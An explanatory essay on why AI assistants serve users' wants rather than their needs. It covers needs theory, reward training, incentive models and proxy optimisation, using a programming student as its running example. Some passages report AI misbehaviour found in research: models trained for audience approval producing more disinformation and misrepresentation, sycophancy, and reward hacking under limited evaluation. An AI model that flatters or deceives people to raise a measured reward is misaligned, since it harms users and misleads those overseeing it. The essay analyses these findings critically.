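# Why current AI systems are needs-blind: commercial objectives and the absence of human needs from their computations

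## What it means to say that AI is needs-blind

AI is needs-blind when its design and operation take no account of what people need. Soheil Human and Ryan Watkins described current systems this way in *Needs and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). A search engine or chatbot may well help someone meet a need, but in their view it does so as a by-product, because needs are not an input to its computations and people expect it mainly to succeed commercially. Other writers blame other causes or see nothing wrong with a machine that gives people what they ask for.

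Suppose a student in her first programming course has an exercise on recursion (functions that call themselves) due at midnight, and a written exam in three weeks with no computer in the room. She pastes the exercise into an AI assistant and asks for the solution. The assistant returns working code within seconds. She hands it in, gets full marks and gives the answer a thumbs-up. She has the finished homework she wanted, but she needs competence, the ability to write such a function herself, which both the exam and the next course require. Practice would have been a satisfier of that need, but she skipped it.

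### Needs, wants and satisfiers

A want is what a person desires or asks for at a given moment, here the finished exercise. A preference is a ranking of options. Tonight the student would rather have the code than a hint, and presumably she would also rather pass the exam than fail it. Economists speak of revealed preference when they infer the ranking from what a person does, such as the student's request for the code. A need is something necessary for a person to function well or avoid serious harm, whether or not she wants it or knows about it.

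The welfare theorist Gough (2014), in *Climate Change and Sustainable Welfare*, distinguishes needs from preferences by what makes statements about them true. Someone's preference for Bowie over the Beatles is a fact about her attitudes, whereas her need for clean water is a fact about human physiology and about water. So a person can need something she has never heard of, as a diabetic can need insulin without knowing it exists.

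A satisfier is a particular thing or activity that meets a need in a given situation. In an example from Human and Watkins (2022), the need is nutrition, and bread, pizza or rice can each meet it. One satisfier may serve several needs, and meeting one need may require several satisfiers. In *Development and human needs*, a chapter first published in 1992, the Chilean economist Max-Neef (2007) applies the distinction more strictly than ordinary speech does. He classes even food and shelter as satisfiers of a need for subsistence, and study as a satisfier of a need for understanding.

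Max-Neef also describes something close to the student's situation, the pseudo-satisfier, which gives people a false sense of having met a need and may in the medium term remove the chance of meeting it. His examples for the need to understand are stereotypes, indoctrination and aggregate economic indicators. Finished homework is another example if the student takes her full marks as a sign that she has grasped recursion. If she knows that she hasn't, the code has helped her meet a deadline without giving her a false sense of understanding.

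Most needs theorists would agree so far. They disagree about what makes something a need, and the answer affects whether the student has one.

One tradition defines needs by harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* explains that many need claims are merely instrumental. An arsonist needs a match, for example, but that gives nobody a reason to hand him one. The philosopher Brian Barry concluded that a need never matters in itself, only for the end that the needed thing serves. David Wiggins answered that "need" also has a categorical sense, in which needing something means having to have it to avoid harm. For Wiggins, the needs that matter morally are those where the harm would be grave, the need is hard to alter and almost nothing could replace the thing needed. The student's claim is middling by that standard, because she can resit an exam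 or change subject.

Colton (2023), in *To Have a Need*, finds Wiggins's account inadequate and argues that needing something means that the expected quality of one's life depends on it in a certain counterfactual way. This definition fits her case better, because how her next few years go plausibly depends on whether she can program.

Gough, restating the theory that he and Len Doyal published in 1991, defines needs as goals that hold for everyone, because anyone who fails to meet them suffers serious harm. Doyal and Gough define serious harm as "fundamental disablement in the pursuit of one's vision of the good". The two basic needs are physical health and autonomy, which is the ability to make informed choices about what to do and how to do it. Below these are eleven intermediate needs, including nutritious food, economic security and appropriate education. The list does not include learning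 recursion, which is one local form that education takes for someone on a programming course.

Critics point out that refrigeration and internet access were once plainly wants, but many people now count them as needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the suspicion this raises, that a need is only a desire that society has come to expect will be satisfied. Distinguishing needs from satisfiers answers only part of the objection. Satisfiers can change while the need stays the same, but somebody still has to decide how far down the list of satisfiers to apply the word "need".

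Needs assessment, Watkins's own field, uses a more practical definition. Kaufman (1981), writing for educators, would restrict the word "need" to gaps in results, so that planners do not mistake a means for an end. A school that decides it "needs" a reading programme may buy one and find that its pupils still cannot read. A companion editorial, *Needs-aware Artificial Intelligence* (Watkins and Human, 2022), recommends a similar definition of needs as gaps between desired accomplishments and current achievements at several interdependent levels. On this view the student has a need, because the course requires her to write a recursive function on paper and she cannot do it, as a ten-minute test would show. She does not "need a tutor", because a tutor is a means. The drawback of this definition is that someone must set the required result. Watkins and Human remark that whoever defines needs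 holds a power that people rarely notice. Whether anyone may define another adult's needs is a separate dispute.

Self-determination theory, a psychological theory of human motivation, gives a fourth definition. Deci and Ryan (2000), in *The “What” and “Why” of Goal Pursuits*, define needs as "innate psychological nutriments" and identify three: competence, relatedness to other people, and autonomy. They test for a need much as one would find out that plants need water, by seeing whether the organism flourishes when something is supplied and declines when it is withheld. The test does not depend on what the person consciously values. Ryan and Deci (2022) contrast these three needs with the vast number of human desires, goals and preferences, which are not needs in this sense.

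A hungry person looks harder for food the longer she goes without, but according to Deci and Ryan, people whose psychological needs go unmet more readily adapt, with defences and substitutes that reduce their direct attempts to meet those needs. If so, the absence of a request to a machine is poor evidence that nothing is missing. Their theory also treats competence as largely the experience of being effective in one's surroundings. A student who gets full marks for borrowed code might have some of that experience for a while, and so feel fine despite a wide gap in results.

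### How a deployed model gets its behaviour

Where needs could enter a system such as the student's assistant depends on what shapes its answers. The assistant runs on a model, which is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure that uses them to turn input text into output text. Developers set the parameters in stages.

Training a language model starts with a very large amount of text and code. After each batch, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters so that it predicts the next fragment of text a little better. This alone enables the model to continue a recursion exercise with a plausible solution, because the data contain many solved exercises.

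Reward signals come next. The model produces several answers to the same request, each answer is scored, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The scores may come from a person who compares two answers, a second model trained to imitate such people, a tally of users' thumbs-up clicks, or a program that runs the code and checks the output. If *x* is everything the model receives and *y* is its answer, training raises the average score *r*(*x*, *y*) over many requests, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier model. The student's ability to write a recursive function in three weeks' time affects the parameters only if it affects *r*. Neither a thumbs-up given at 11 p.m. nor a check that the code runs can reflect that later ability.

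User tests are cruder. A company serves each of two candidate versions to a random share of its users, then compares how many users return the next day, how many messages they send, and how often they approve of an answer. It releases the version that does better. The model's parameters need not change during a test, but after enough rounds the released version has the traits that raised whatever the company counted, much as a herd changes when a farmer keeps breeding from the cows that give the most milk.

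Once a version is in service, its answer also depends on context, which is everything the model receives at run time. Context includes the request and earlier turns of the conversation, and may include uploaded files, search results, notes saved from previous conversations, and standing instructions from the company that operates the product. If that company adds an instruction to offer beginners a hint before a solution, what the student gets changes that same evening, without retraining.

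### Human and Watkins's argument

The US National Research Council defined technology by its goal of modifying the world "to meet human needs". The investor and author Kai-Fu Lee predicts that AI will learn to serve those needs, and the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman makes serving them a main purpose of human-centred AI, an approach that puts users at the centre of design. Human and Watkins start from these claims, ask what would have to be in place for AI to meet human needs, and find that most of it is missing.

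Human and Watkins do not expect the AI systems under development at Meta, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Baidu and elsewhere to have any direct knowledge of people's needs. Some of these systems may help people meet needs, but often as "an unintentional secondary benefit", and not because needs were an input to the computation. The companies could not simply decide to do better, because no technical, legal or ethical framework exists for doing so with any rigour. Human and Watkins see human-centred AI as a step in the right direction, but its literature tends to mention needs without defining them or explaining how a developer would find out whether a product had met one. It relies on developers to recognise other people's needs by talking to them and watching them. Development economists tried the same with the needs of people in the poorest countries, and Human and Watkins judge from that experience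 that it does not work.

The paper argues that "without any tools for systematic assessment of needs", commercial success dominates what individuals, organisations and societies expect from AI. This explanation attributes the problem to the missing tools as much as to greed. The paper also makes a stronger criticism: existing economic and power structures tend to turn AI development into "wants-serving machinery", some institutions have a conflict of interest with any alternative, and tinkering with the technology will not reverse the trend. A footnote in the preprint says more bluntly that many companies aim at their own benefit, and that users are often the product and not the customer. The paper does not try to work out how much each explanation contributes.

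Watkins and Human give a reason why a market would favour wants over needs even if nobody intended it. Finding out what people want is not always easy, but it is much easier than identifying and ranking what they need, and customers may spend their money on what they want. They warn that if scholars and developers give up on making "need" precise, AI will merely help people meet their "transitory wants", along with some needs by accident, "though we would have a hard time knowing it".

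Human and Watkins list seven barriers:

- Nobody has an agreed definition of need. Health care alone has at least five interpretations of the word.
- Need is entangled with values, rights, wants, preferences and motivations, which makes it hard to model separately.
- People confuse needs with satisfiers, and engineers do not know whether to represent either one as a variable, a function, a process or something else.
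- Measures of needs, and of whether something has met them, are few and inconsistent.
- Needs-blind AI already dominates.
- Guidelines, standards and regulations leave needs out, although they cover privacy and bias.
- Philosophers, psychologists, social workers and computer scientists who study needs do so in separate circles, so there is no community to which a developer could turn.

They also warn that a system which did know people's needs could manipulate them.

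Their most useful passage for thinking about chatbots is a brief discussion of an earlier paper on conversational AI, which expressed the hope that systems would let users convey their needs as easily as they would to another person. They point out that this hope assumes people can tell their needs from their wants and express them in a form a machine can handle. It also assumes that the individual's needs come before those of other people and organisations, and that the machine can easily work out what would satisfy a given need in a given context. And it leaves open how the system should behave when what a person seems to need differs from what she requests. That omission matters in the student's case, because her request was clear and an assistant that understood it perfectly would still have handed over the code.

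On technique they offer little, but there is one concrete pointer. They suggest that developers complement the usual statistical methods with analyses of necessity and sufficiency, for which the computer scientist Judea Pearl has proposed formulas. Pearl's probability of necessity is the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without a given cause, among cases where both cause and outcome did occur:

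PN = P(*Y* would have been false had *X* been false | *X* true, *Y* true)

If *X* is practice and *Y* is passing the exam, the probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that a student who practised and passed would have failed without the practice. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that a student who neither practised nor passed would have passed had she practised. A predictive model can learn that students who practise tend to pass and still have no estimate of either probability, because keenness may lead students both to practise and to pass. A machine would have to estimate something like these probabilities to tell a satisfier from a habit of successful people. Human and Watkins do not carry out such an analysis.

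*Needs and Artificial Intelligence* is a call to action. It contains no experiment, product audit or other study, so the sentence about Meta, Google and the rest states what two informed people expected. They write that they "do not propose answers" and want to start a conversation among disciplines. They submitted the paper on 18 February 2022, nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and say they mainly have in mind narrow AI, systems built for particular tasks. Their description of the industry may be right, but it is a hypothesis, and evidence about today's assistants has to come from elsewhere.

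### Input, objective and evaluation

Human and Watkins place systems on a continuum. At one end are needs-blind systems, which disregard needs in design "and/or" implementation, and at the other are needs-based systems, which make needs their most central aspect. "Needs-aware" covers every system that is not needs-blind. The "and/or" creates a problem, because a system can take careful account of needs at one point and none at another, and such a system has no place on a single continuum. To say that AI is needs-blind is to make three separable claims.

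It can mean that needs are missing from the **input**, so the system neither receives nor infers what this person needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates dispositional needs, which people have in general, such as the need for sleep, from occurrent needs, which are unfulfilled now. Any large language model has been trained on plenty of text saying that students need practice. But the pasted exercise alone does not show whether this student lacks the skill tonight, since a professional programmer checking a solution for a friend could paste in the same words.

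It can also mean that needs are missing from the **objective**, the quantity that developers train, select or tune the system to increase. In the notation above, *r* does not vary with the student's competence, and neither does the figure the company uses to pick the winning version. Gough's theory implies that an objective based on needs would level off, because needs have thresholds beyond which more of a satisfier yields no further benefit. A count of messages or daily visits has no such ceiling. Once the student can write recursive functions reliably, her next visit to the recursion exercises would not increase an objective based on that need, but it would still add to a count of visits. In Gough's theory, a surplus in one need also cannot make up for a shortfall in another, as more education does not help someone who is starving.

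Finally, needs may be missing from the **evaluation**, meaning that nobody checks afterwards whether the system met them. The developer, a university or a regulator could do this. Evaluation is easy to confuse with the objective because the same exam result can serve as either. The result is part of the evaluation when someone only measures it, and becomes part of the objective once the company uses it to train the system or choose between versions.

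Several imaginary products for the same student show how these come apart.

| Product | Her need in the input? | Need in the objective? | Need in the evaluation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant that sees only the pasted exercise; the company trains it on user ratings and counts daily visits | No | No | No |
| The same assistant, with her exam date and past mistakes in its saved notes | Yes | No | No |
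| The same assistant with the notes, while her university compares exam results of users and non-users and the company ignores the findings | Yes | No | Yes |
| Assistant without the notes, trained on teachers' scores for how well an answer would instruct a beginner; nobody tests beginners | No | Yes, by proxy | No |
| Fixed set of exercises, identical for everyone, in the version after which most students passed | No | Yes | Yes |

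The assistant with the saved notes has all the information a good tutor would want, but its training still favours whatever earns an immediate thumbs-up. The fixed exercises hold no information about anyone and could have been printed as a booklet, yet they may serve the student's need better than any other product in the table. Most of the favourable entries also use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing one cares about. Teachers' scores and exam passes both stand in for learning, but a student can also pass an exam by memorising past papers.

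Human and Watkins make all three claims without separating them. Their remark about needs as an input to the computation belongs in the table's first column of answers, their sentence about commercial success is at least partly about the objective, and their complaint that developers could not tell whether a product had met a need is about evaluation. The claims need different evidence. Examining what an assistant stores about its users tests only the claim about input, while only the developer's training and release decisions can show what the objective is. The problems they describe also need different remedies. Better information about the student will not help her if the system is still rewarded for finished code, and developers cannot reward learning until someone can measure whether she learned.

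## The view that commercial objectives are the cause

According to the commercial explanation, the assistant gives the programming student finished code because finished code earns its maker money. The company sells to whoever will pay, keeps the versions of its product that raise revenue or use, and trains on quantities it can count. This can happen even if everyone at the company cares whether she learns. Human and Watkins make this kind of claim about institutions with their phrase "wants-serving machinery". If they are right, a kinder chief executive facing the same customers, investors and rivals would end up with much the same product.

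### Who pays, and for what

Sellers learn what to make from what people will pay. In *Principles of Economics*, the Victorian economist Marshall describes a man who buys ten pounds of tea a year at two shillings a pound but would not buy an eleventh at that price. Marshall calls two shillings the man's "demand price" for the tenth pound, which measures what that pound is worth to him. This definition assumes that the amount of money he has stays the same. With half the income, he might buy only four pounds, even if he liked tea just as much. The price someone will pay therefore depends on how much he wants a thing and how much money he has, and his needs affect it only through those two.

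Economists call desire backed by money effective demand. It can leave out a need because the person has no money, as when a homeless family's need for a flat adds nothing to demand in the housing market. It can also leave out a need because the person does not want what would meet it. The student could pay for a tutor that withholds answers, but she does not want one at eleven at night. *Economic institutions and the satisfaction of human needs* (Gough, 1994) compares economic systems, including free-market capitalism and state socialism, by how well they satisfy needs. This comparison would be of little use if sales figures were already an adequate measure of how well needs are satisfied.

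Demand and need overlap a great deal. Hungry people with money buy food, and grocers feed them without any theory of need. The commercial explanation is about the cases where demand and need differ.

A student can use a free assistant without any purchasing power, but somebody else pays for it: an advertiser (ChatGPT now carries advertising), a university that buys licences, or an investor who expects growth. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, imagine a doctor who consults a medical model sponsored by a drug company. Other things being equal, the model favours better treatments, but it also favours the sponsor's drugs. An essay from RadicalxChange (2019) made the same complaint about social media, where companies design algorithms to keep users engaged because engagement is good for share prices. In both cases, the company has to satisfy a customer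 other than the person whose needs are at stake.

### Selection without intent

User tests can lead a company to remove the teaching from an assistant even though no one proposed doing so. Hints annoy some students, who then try a rival product, so versions with fewer hints tend to score better when the company measures how many students return the next day.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested this kind of selection experimentally. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. A simulated audience of 20 personas, played by another language model, chose between two messages on the same subject. El and Zou then trained each model on the messages the majority preferred. In a second variant, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.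 Finally, they compared the trained models head-to-head with the untrained ones on new material and used GPT-4o to check for misrepresentation, disinformation, populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour.

The trained models generally won more customers, votes and engagement. Harmful content also rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, despite instructions to stay truthful. In the most striking case, Qwen's social media posts beat the untrained model's about 57.5% of the time, while the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama was the exception: its posts became more engaging but contained less disinformation. The link between gain and harm is weaker than the title suggests. One round of training raised Qwen's rate of misrepresentation in sales pitches from 0.9% to 1.4%, but raised its success with buyers by less than a tenth of a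 percentage point.

This is good evidence that selection for approval can produce behavior nobody asked for. It is weaker evidence about needs, because El and Zou measured falsehood and incitement, not whether anyone lacked something they needed. The models were small and the audiences mostly artificial, although real people also preferred the trained Llama's product pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. The best-known case in a deployed product is the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

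Competition can keep the selection going even after a company notices the result. Suppose two companies each serve 50 students with assistants that give hints. One switches to finished code and draws 30 students from the other, which then switches too. Each company is back to 50 students, and none of the students is learning, but either company would lose customers if it returned to hints by itself. *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026) reviews similar results, in which competition lowers total welfare even though each provider's model has become more accurate.

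### Paying for the part that can be measured

Economists had worked out a more general version of the problem for human workers. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked how an employer should pay someone whose job has several parts when only some can be measured. Their leading example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a geography teacher in South Carolina who gave her pupils the answers to a state test to improve her own rating.

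In the model, a worker divides attention between a measured task, *t*₁, and an unmeasured one, *t*₂. The employer gains *B*(*t*₁, *t*₂), and the worker bears a cost *C*(*t*₁, *t*₂) in effort. Pay consists of a fixed sum plus a rate α for each unit of measured performance. When the tasks compete for attention, a higher α draws the worker away from the unmeasured task. If the worker is indifferent to risk and still gives both tasks some attention, the best rate is

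α = *B*₁ − *B*₂ × (*C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂)

Here *B*₁ and *B*₂ are what the employer gains from a little more attention to each task, and the ratio *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ is how much attention the unmeasured task loses for each unit the measured one gains. If an extra hour of test drill is worth 3, an extra hour on curiosity is worth 4, and each hour of drill takes half an hour from curiosity, the employer should pay 3 − 4 × ½ = 1 for drill. If the displacement is large enough, the best rate is zero or negative. If the tasks help each other, so that *C*₁₂ is negative, the employer should pay more than 3.

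Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that a fixed wage with no incentive can be best. Their example is a building contractor whose work is worthless to the homeowner without some attention to detail, which can't be measured. The proof assumes that the contractor is willing to do a certain amount of work without a bonus and to divide it as the homeowner asks.

The theory applies directly to the people who build an assistant. A product team with a bonus for daily use has limited time, and any hour it spends on whether beginners learn is an hour not spent raising daily use. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the theory to the model as well. They assume that a trained model behaves as if it were dividing a limited budget of effort among many qualities of an answer, and that its evaluation covers only some of them. If λ is the degree to which evaluation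 drives the model's behaviour, a quality outside the evaluation keeps only 1 − λ of the weight it deserves. With λ at 0.8, the student's competence would count for a fifth of its true importance. Wang and Huang give the example of sycophancy, in which training gives too much weight to pleasing raters if they struggle to tell an uncomfortable truth from a pleasing error.

They conclude that the unmeasured qualities get less effort than they would in an ideal allocation. A product can fall short of the ideal and still leave people much better off than they were without it, so this result alone does not establish harm.

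### When a partial objective does harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) that, under certain conditions, a system pursuing an incomplete objective eventually leaves people worse off than they were when it started.

In their model, the state of the world *s* has *L* attributes that people value, and utility *U* rises with each of them. Resources are limited, which they express as a constraint *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *C* also rises with each attribute, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a floor below which it cannot fall. The designer gives the system a proxy that depends on only *J* of the *L* attributes, and the system changes the world step by step until the proxy can go no higher.

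Their first theorem is that if the process settles, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above that value, the system could reduce it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy and score higher, so the process would not yet have settled.

That may be harmless if the floors are comfortable. The second theorem therefore requires two conditions:

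- For any level of utility, the states that are both feasible and at least that good form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and bounded. Loosely, a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or bad.
- At least one omitted attribute has a sufficiently low floor.

If compactness holds, then for any level of utility, however low, there is a floor low enough that optimising the proxy leaves utility at or below that level. The loss is "arbitrarily" large in this sense, but it may be modest if the floor is fixed in advance. The theorem also includes the converse, that without compactness the guarantee fails for at least one incomplete proxy.

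Compactness is a reasonable assumption when returns diminish. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by the resources that increase uses. If sensitivity shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows, the set is compact, given some technical conditions.

Let *a* be the convenience the student gets from the assistant and *b* the competence she gains, with *a* + *b* = 10 because her time is limited. The true value to her is ln *a* + ln *b*, where ln is the natural logarithm, so each further unit of either is worth less than the one before. The company's system maximises only *a*.

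| Convenience *a* (the proxy) | Competence *b* | True value ln *a* + ln *b* |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |

At the start she has too little convenience. Another unit of it adds roughly 1/*a* to her value and takes away roughly 1/*b*, so she gains from the exchange as long as *a* is smaller than *b*. An assistant that explains error messages and saves her an hour of searching helps her at this stage. Past (5, 5), each exchange takes away more value than it adds, but the proxy keeps rising at the same rate and so doesn't show that her value has begun to fall. A company that looked only at early results would see convenience and value rising together and might well conclude that the proxy was sound.

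The outcome depends as much on how low her competence can fall as on the proxy. If weekly classroom exercises guaranteed her a competence of at least 3, the system would stop at (7, 3), where her value is 3.04, still better than where she began. With a minimum of 2, she would end up exactly as well off as at the start. Severe losses occur only if her competence can fall nearly to zero, where its logarithm, and therefore her value, drops without limit.

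Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommender with four valued attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The designers include only the first two in the proxy, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure. As the recommender optimizes this proxy, overall utility rises, levels off and then falls. The same happens with every other pair of attributes, including diversity and well-being, the two a public-spirited designer might pick. The theorem therefore does not depend on the profit motive, and anyone who cites it against commercial AI must also explain why companies in particular would choose a bad proxy or pursue it too far.

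Commercial objectives may discourage companies from using the paper's remedies. A designer can forbid the system to change the omitted attributes, or can keep replacing the proxy with whichever attributes matter most at the moment. For the student, the second remedy means pursuing convenience only up to (5, 5), so someone must track her competence and be willing to stop there. If revenue follows convenience (*a*), a company earns more at (9, 1) than at (5, 5). It then has little reason to pay for measurements of competence (*b*), and a financial reason to ignore any it has.

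Including the need in the objective may not be enough either, if the objective also rewards steps towards meeting it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an example in which a system receives a large reward *M* for reaching a goal, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can earn more. The designer mistakenly adds a reward of *M*/20 for each step the system remains at an intermediate stage. If *M* is 100 and the wait is 1,000 steps, reaching the goal brings about 0.1 per step and staying at the intermediate stage brings 5, so the best policy is never to reach the goal. A tutoring company that receives a large bonus for each student who masters recursion and a small fee for each day of study could face the same choice, because students stop paying the fee once they have mastered it.

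### When customers can punish failure

Defenders of markets reasonably reply that a company that fails its customers loses them, and that several companies with different faults may serve people better than any one of them would alone.

Collina and colleagues formalise this reply. In their model a user, Alice, consults AI providers who each want something different from her decision. They assume that some non-negative weighted combination of the providers' objectives is close to her own. In the medical example, each company's model favours that company's drugs, but if every relevant manufacturer offers a model, these biases cancel out and the average of their objectives is the doctor's own. When Alice can evaluate each provider and then choose the best, she does about as well in equilibrium as she would with a perfectly aligned model, even though none of the providers is aligned with her.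 The paper's experiments with opinion polls lend some support to the assumption, since combinations of language models' answers matched people's opinions more closely than any single model did. A follow-up, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026), shows that every user gets close to a benchmark utility if providers can tailor their behaviour to each user and a somewhat similar condition holds across the market. But the benchmark is what a perfectly aligned provider could achieve with only the information that all providers share, so the guarantee does not include the benefit of knowing about the student's exam if only one provider knows about it.

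The condition on biases is the harder one to meet in the student's case. Drug companies' biases cancel because they point in different directions. If every company that makes assistants gains from convenience and none gains from competence, no weighted average of their objectives will include competence, even if the companies differ in price, style or politics.

Even where the condition holds, providers compete to serve the utility Alice acts on. If she chooses an assistant by how quickly it finishes her homework, providers will compete to finish it quickly. Competition would serve her need only if she judged the assistants by what she could do in the exam.

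Some customers judge by results. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that commercial construction contracts commonly penalise delay, while home remodelling contracts rarely do. They attribute this to commercial buyers' greater ability to specify and monitor quality, which makes it safe to reward speed. Similarly, a software firm that buys a coding assistant can run the code, count the defects and switch supplier. A university could compare the exam results of students with and without an AI assistant before renewing the licence. But it would be paying for students' competence only if it cared more about those results than about the price or a fall in complaints.

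Subscriptions make the user the payer, which removes the sponsor's influence. They also reward the company for keeping her, but whether that helps her depends on what makes her leave. Suppose that handing over finished code brings in an extra $5 per student, and that each cancellation loses the company $60 in future revenue. The threat of cancellation then protects students only if more than one in twelve would leave because the assistant had failed to teach them. If an assistant deletes customers' files, far more than that will leave, since the damage is immediate and the cause is obvious. A student who fails an exam three weeks later may blame the lecturer, the exam or herself. She cannot compare her result with the one she would have got by practising, so she cannot easily tell how much the assistant harmed it.

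Reputation is therefore least effective against slow harms, particularly when they have several possible causes or when every rival product has the same effect. It is little better at preventing harms to people who are not customers. El and Zou point out that the public usually suffers the harm from disinformation, while the organisation behind it may face consequences only if a court finds it liable. This is one reason for proposals to change the law.

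Commerce is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for needs-blind AI. The same theorem would apply to a charity that trained a free tutor on thumbs-up clicks. A company whose customers checked for lasting skill would have a reason to teach it. The profit motive does the most damage when measuring the need costs money and the people who would have to pay for the measurement earn more without it.

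## The view that missing information about needs is the cause

On this view, AI is needs-blind because its makers observe behaviour, which is a poor guide to need. The staff of a charity choosing a free assistant for the programming student may sincerely want her to learn, but they see much the same things a company sees: what she types, how long she stays, whether she clicks thumbs-up and whether she comes back. If they pick the version that students use most, they may well pick the one that hands over finished code.

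Economists and computer scientists have developed the argument mainly for recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or products a person sees. Only part of the argument applies to chatbots.

### The inversion problem

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) describes an imaginary "smart pantry" that monitors what its owner eats and orders more of it. The maker sells the pantry like any other appliance, so the maker profits only if the owner likes it enough to buy another or recommend it. The owner has a weakness for Doritos and used to limit how many she ate by keeping only a few small bags in the house. Since the small bags empty quickly, the pantry starts ordering large ones. It never runs out of milk and it predicts her eating very well, but she now eats more Doritos than she wants to.

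The pantry's designers treated an inversion problem as a prediction problem. Prediction means estimating what a person will do, whereas inversion means working back from what she did to the mental state behind it. Kleinberg et al. compare inversion with sonar. A submarine commander can turn the return times of sound waves into distances only with a physical theory of how temperature, pressure and salinity affect the speed of sound. Inferring mental states from behaviour similarly requires a psychological theory that covers impulse, habit and fatigue. Without one, a million more records of empty bags would improve the pantry's prediction that the owner will finish the next bag, but would not help it infer whether she wanted the bag in the house.

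Their best evidence is an audit of Facebook by Agan and colleagues. In the United States, Facebook's Feed ranked posts from friends of another race lower, and in India it ranked Muslim friends' posts lower for Hindu users, even after the auditors allowed for how much the content interested each user. Users said they valued both groups' posts about equally. The auditors did not find the same bias in "People You May Know", where users choose more deliberately, and in a laboratory experiment time pressure seemed to increase the bias. The Feed algorithm probably learned it from quick, automatic reactions. This is fairly direct evidence that people's behaviour differs from their considered preferences. But Facebook sells advertising, so we cannot tell from the audit what a company without that motive would have built.

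Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even an observer who can predict a person's every action cannot infer what she wants from those actions alone. They describe a person by a reward function, which scores outcomes by how much she wants them, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all her biases. Any reward function fits any behaviour if the observer pairs it with a suitable planner. For example, a student's request for finished code is consistent with her wanting only full marks and pursuing them efficiently. It is equally consistent with her wanting to learn but giving in at eleven at night, or with her wanting to fail and always choosing the action least likely to achieve that.

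Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help either, because the perverse explanation is about as simple as the sensible one, and some useless explanations are simpler than both. The observer has to add an assumption about what counts as a mistake. People make such assumptions about each other and often agree, so the theorem does not make inference hopeless, but it does mean that the makers of AI lack such an assumption as well as data.

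Even a successful inversion would recover a person's preferences but not her needs. In *The Inversion Problem*, "preferences" are what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously. A diabetic who has never heard of insulin will not ask for it however long she deliberates. To serve a need on purpose, a system has to infer considered preferences from behaviour and then work out the need. The second step depends on facts about bodies, courses and exams that may not appear in the person's behaviour or her mind.

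### A platform that wants to help but sees only engagement

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) mathematically model a platform whose only aim is to make its users better off. Anything that goes wrong in the model therefore comes from how the platform infers what its users want, not from a profit motive.

A user scrolls through a stream of posts or videos. Two decision processes share control of her: "system 1", which is impulsive and reacts to the item in front of her, and "system 2", which is reflective and looks ahead. The model treats system 2's preferences as her real ones. It has four parameters:

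- *v̄*, the value of the content, is the average benefit system 2 gets from an item while it is still interested.
- *W*, the outside option, is what she would gain by spending the same time on something else.
- *q*, the span, is the probability after each item that system 2 still wants more.
- *p*, the moreishness, is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, in which case she goes on to the next item without considering whether to leave.

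While system 2 is interested, each item gives her a net benefit of *v̄* − *W*. Because system 2 loses interest with probability 1 − *q* after each item, this lasts for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. Then she has had enough, but she leaves only when an item fails to appeal to system 1. That takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, each of which gives her nothing and costs her *W*. Her expected utility *S* and expected session length *T* are therefore

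*S* = (*v̄* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

*T* = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

She also uses System 2 to decide whether to open the app, and with it she can estimate how a visit will turn out. If *S* would be negative, she stays away, and both quantities are zero.

Suppose *v̄* = 3, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8. System 2 stays interested for five items on average and gains 2 from each. The platform then tries increasingly moreish content and keeps everything else the same.

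| Moreishness *p* | Session length *T*, which the platform sees | Utility *S*, which it does not see |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.91 | 0 | 0 |

At *p* = 0.9 she watches fourteen items when she wanted five, and loses nine-tenths of the benefit. Her utility reaches zero at *p* = 10/11 (about 0.909), where sessions average fifteen items. Above that, visits are no longer worth making and she quits. In the platform's data she looks increasingly keen until she suddenly leaves, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". They prove that when only moreishness varies, the content that maximises engagement always leaves the user with zero utility.

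A rise in engagement can also mean that the user is better off. If the platform finds content that holds system 2's interest for longer, with a span of 8/9 and no moreishness, sessions average nine items, the same as at *p* = 0.8, but her utility is 18 instead of 6. A platform can't distinguish these two changes by measuring average session length.

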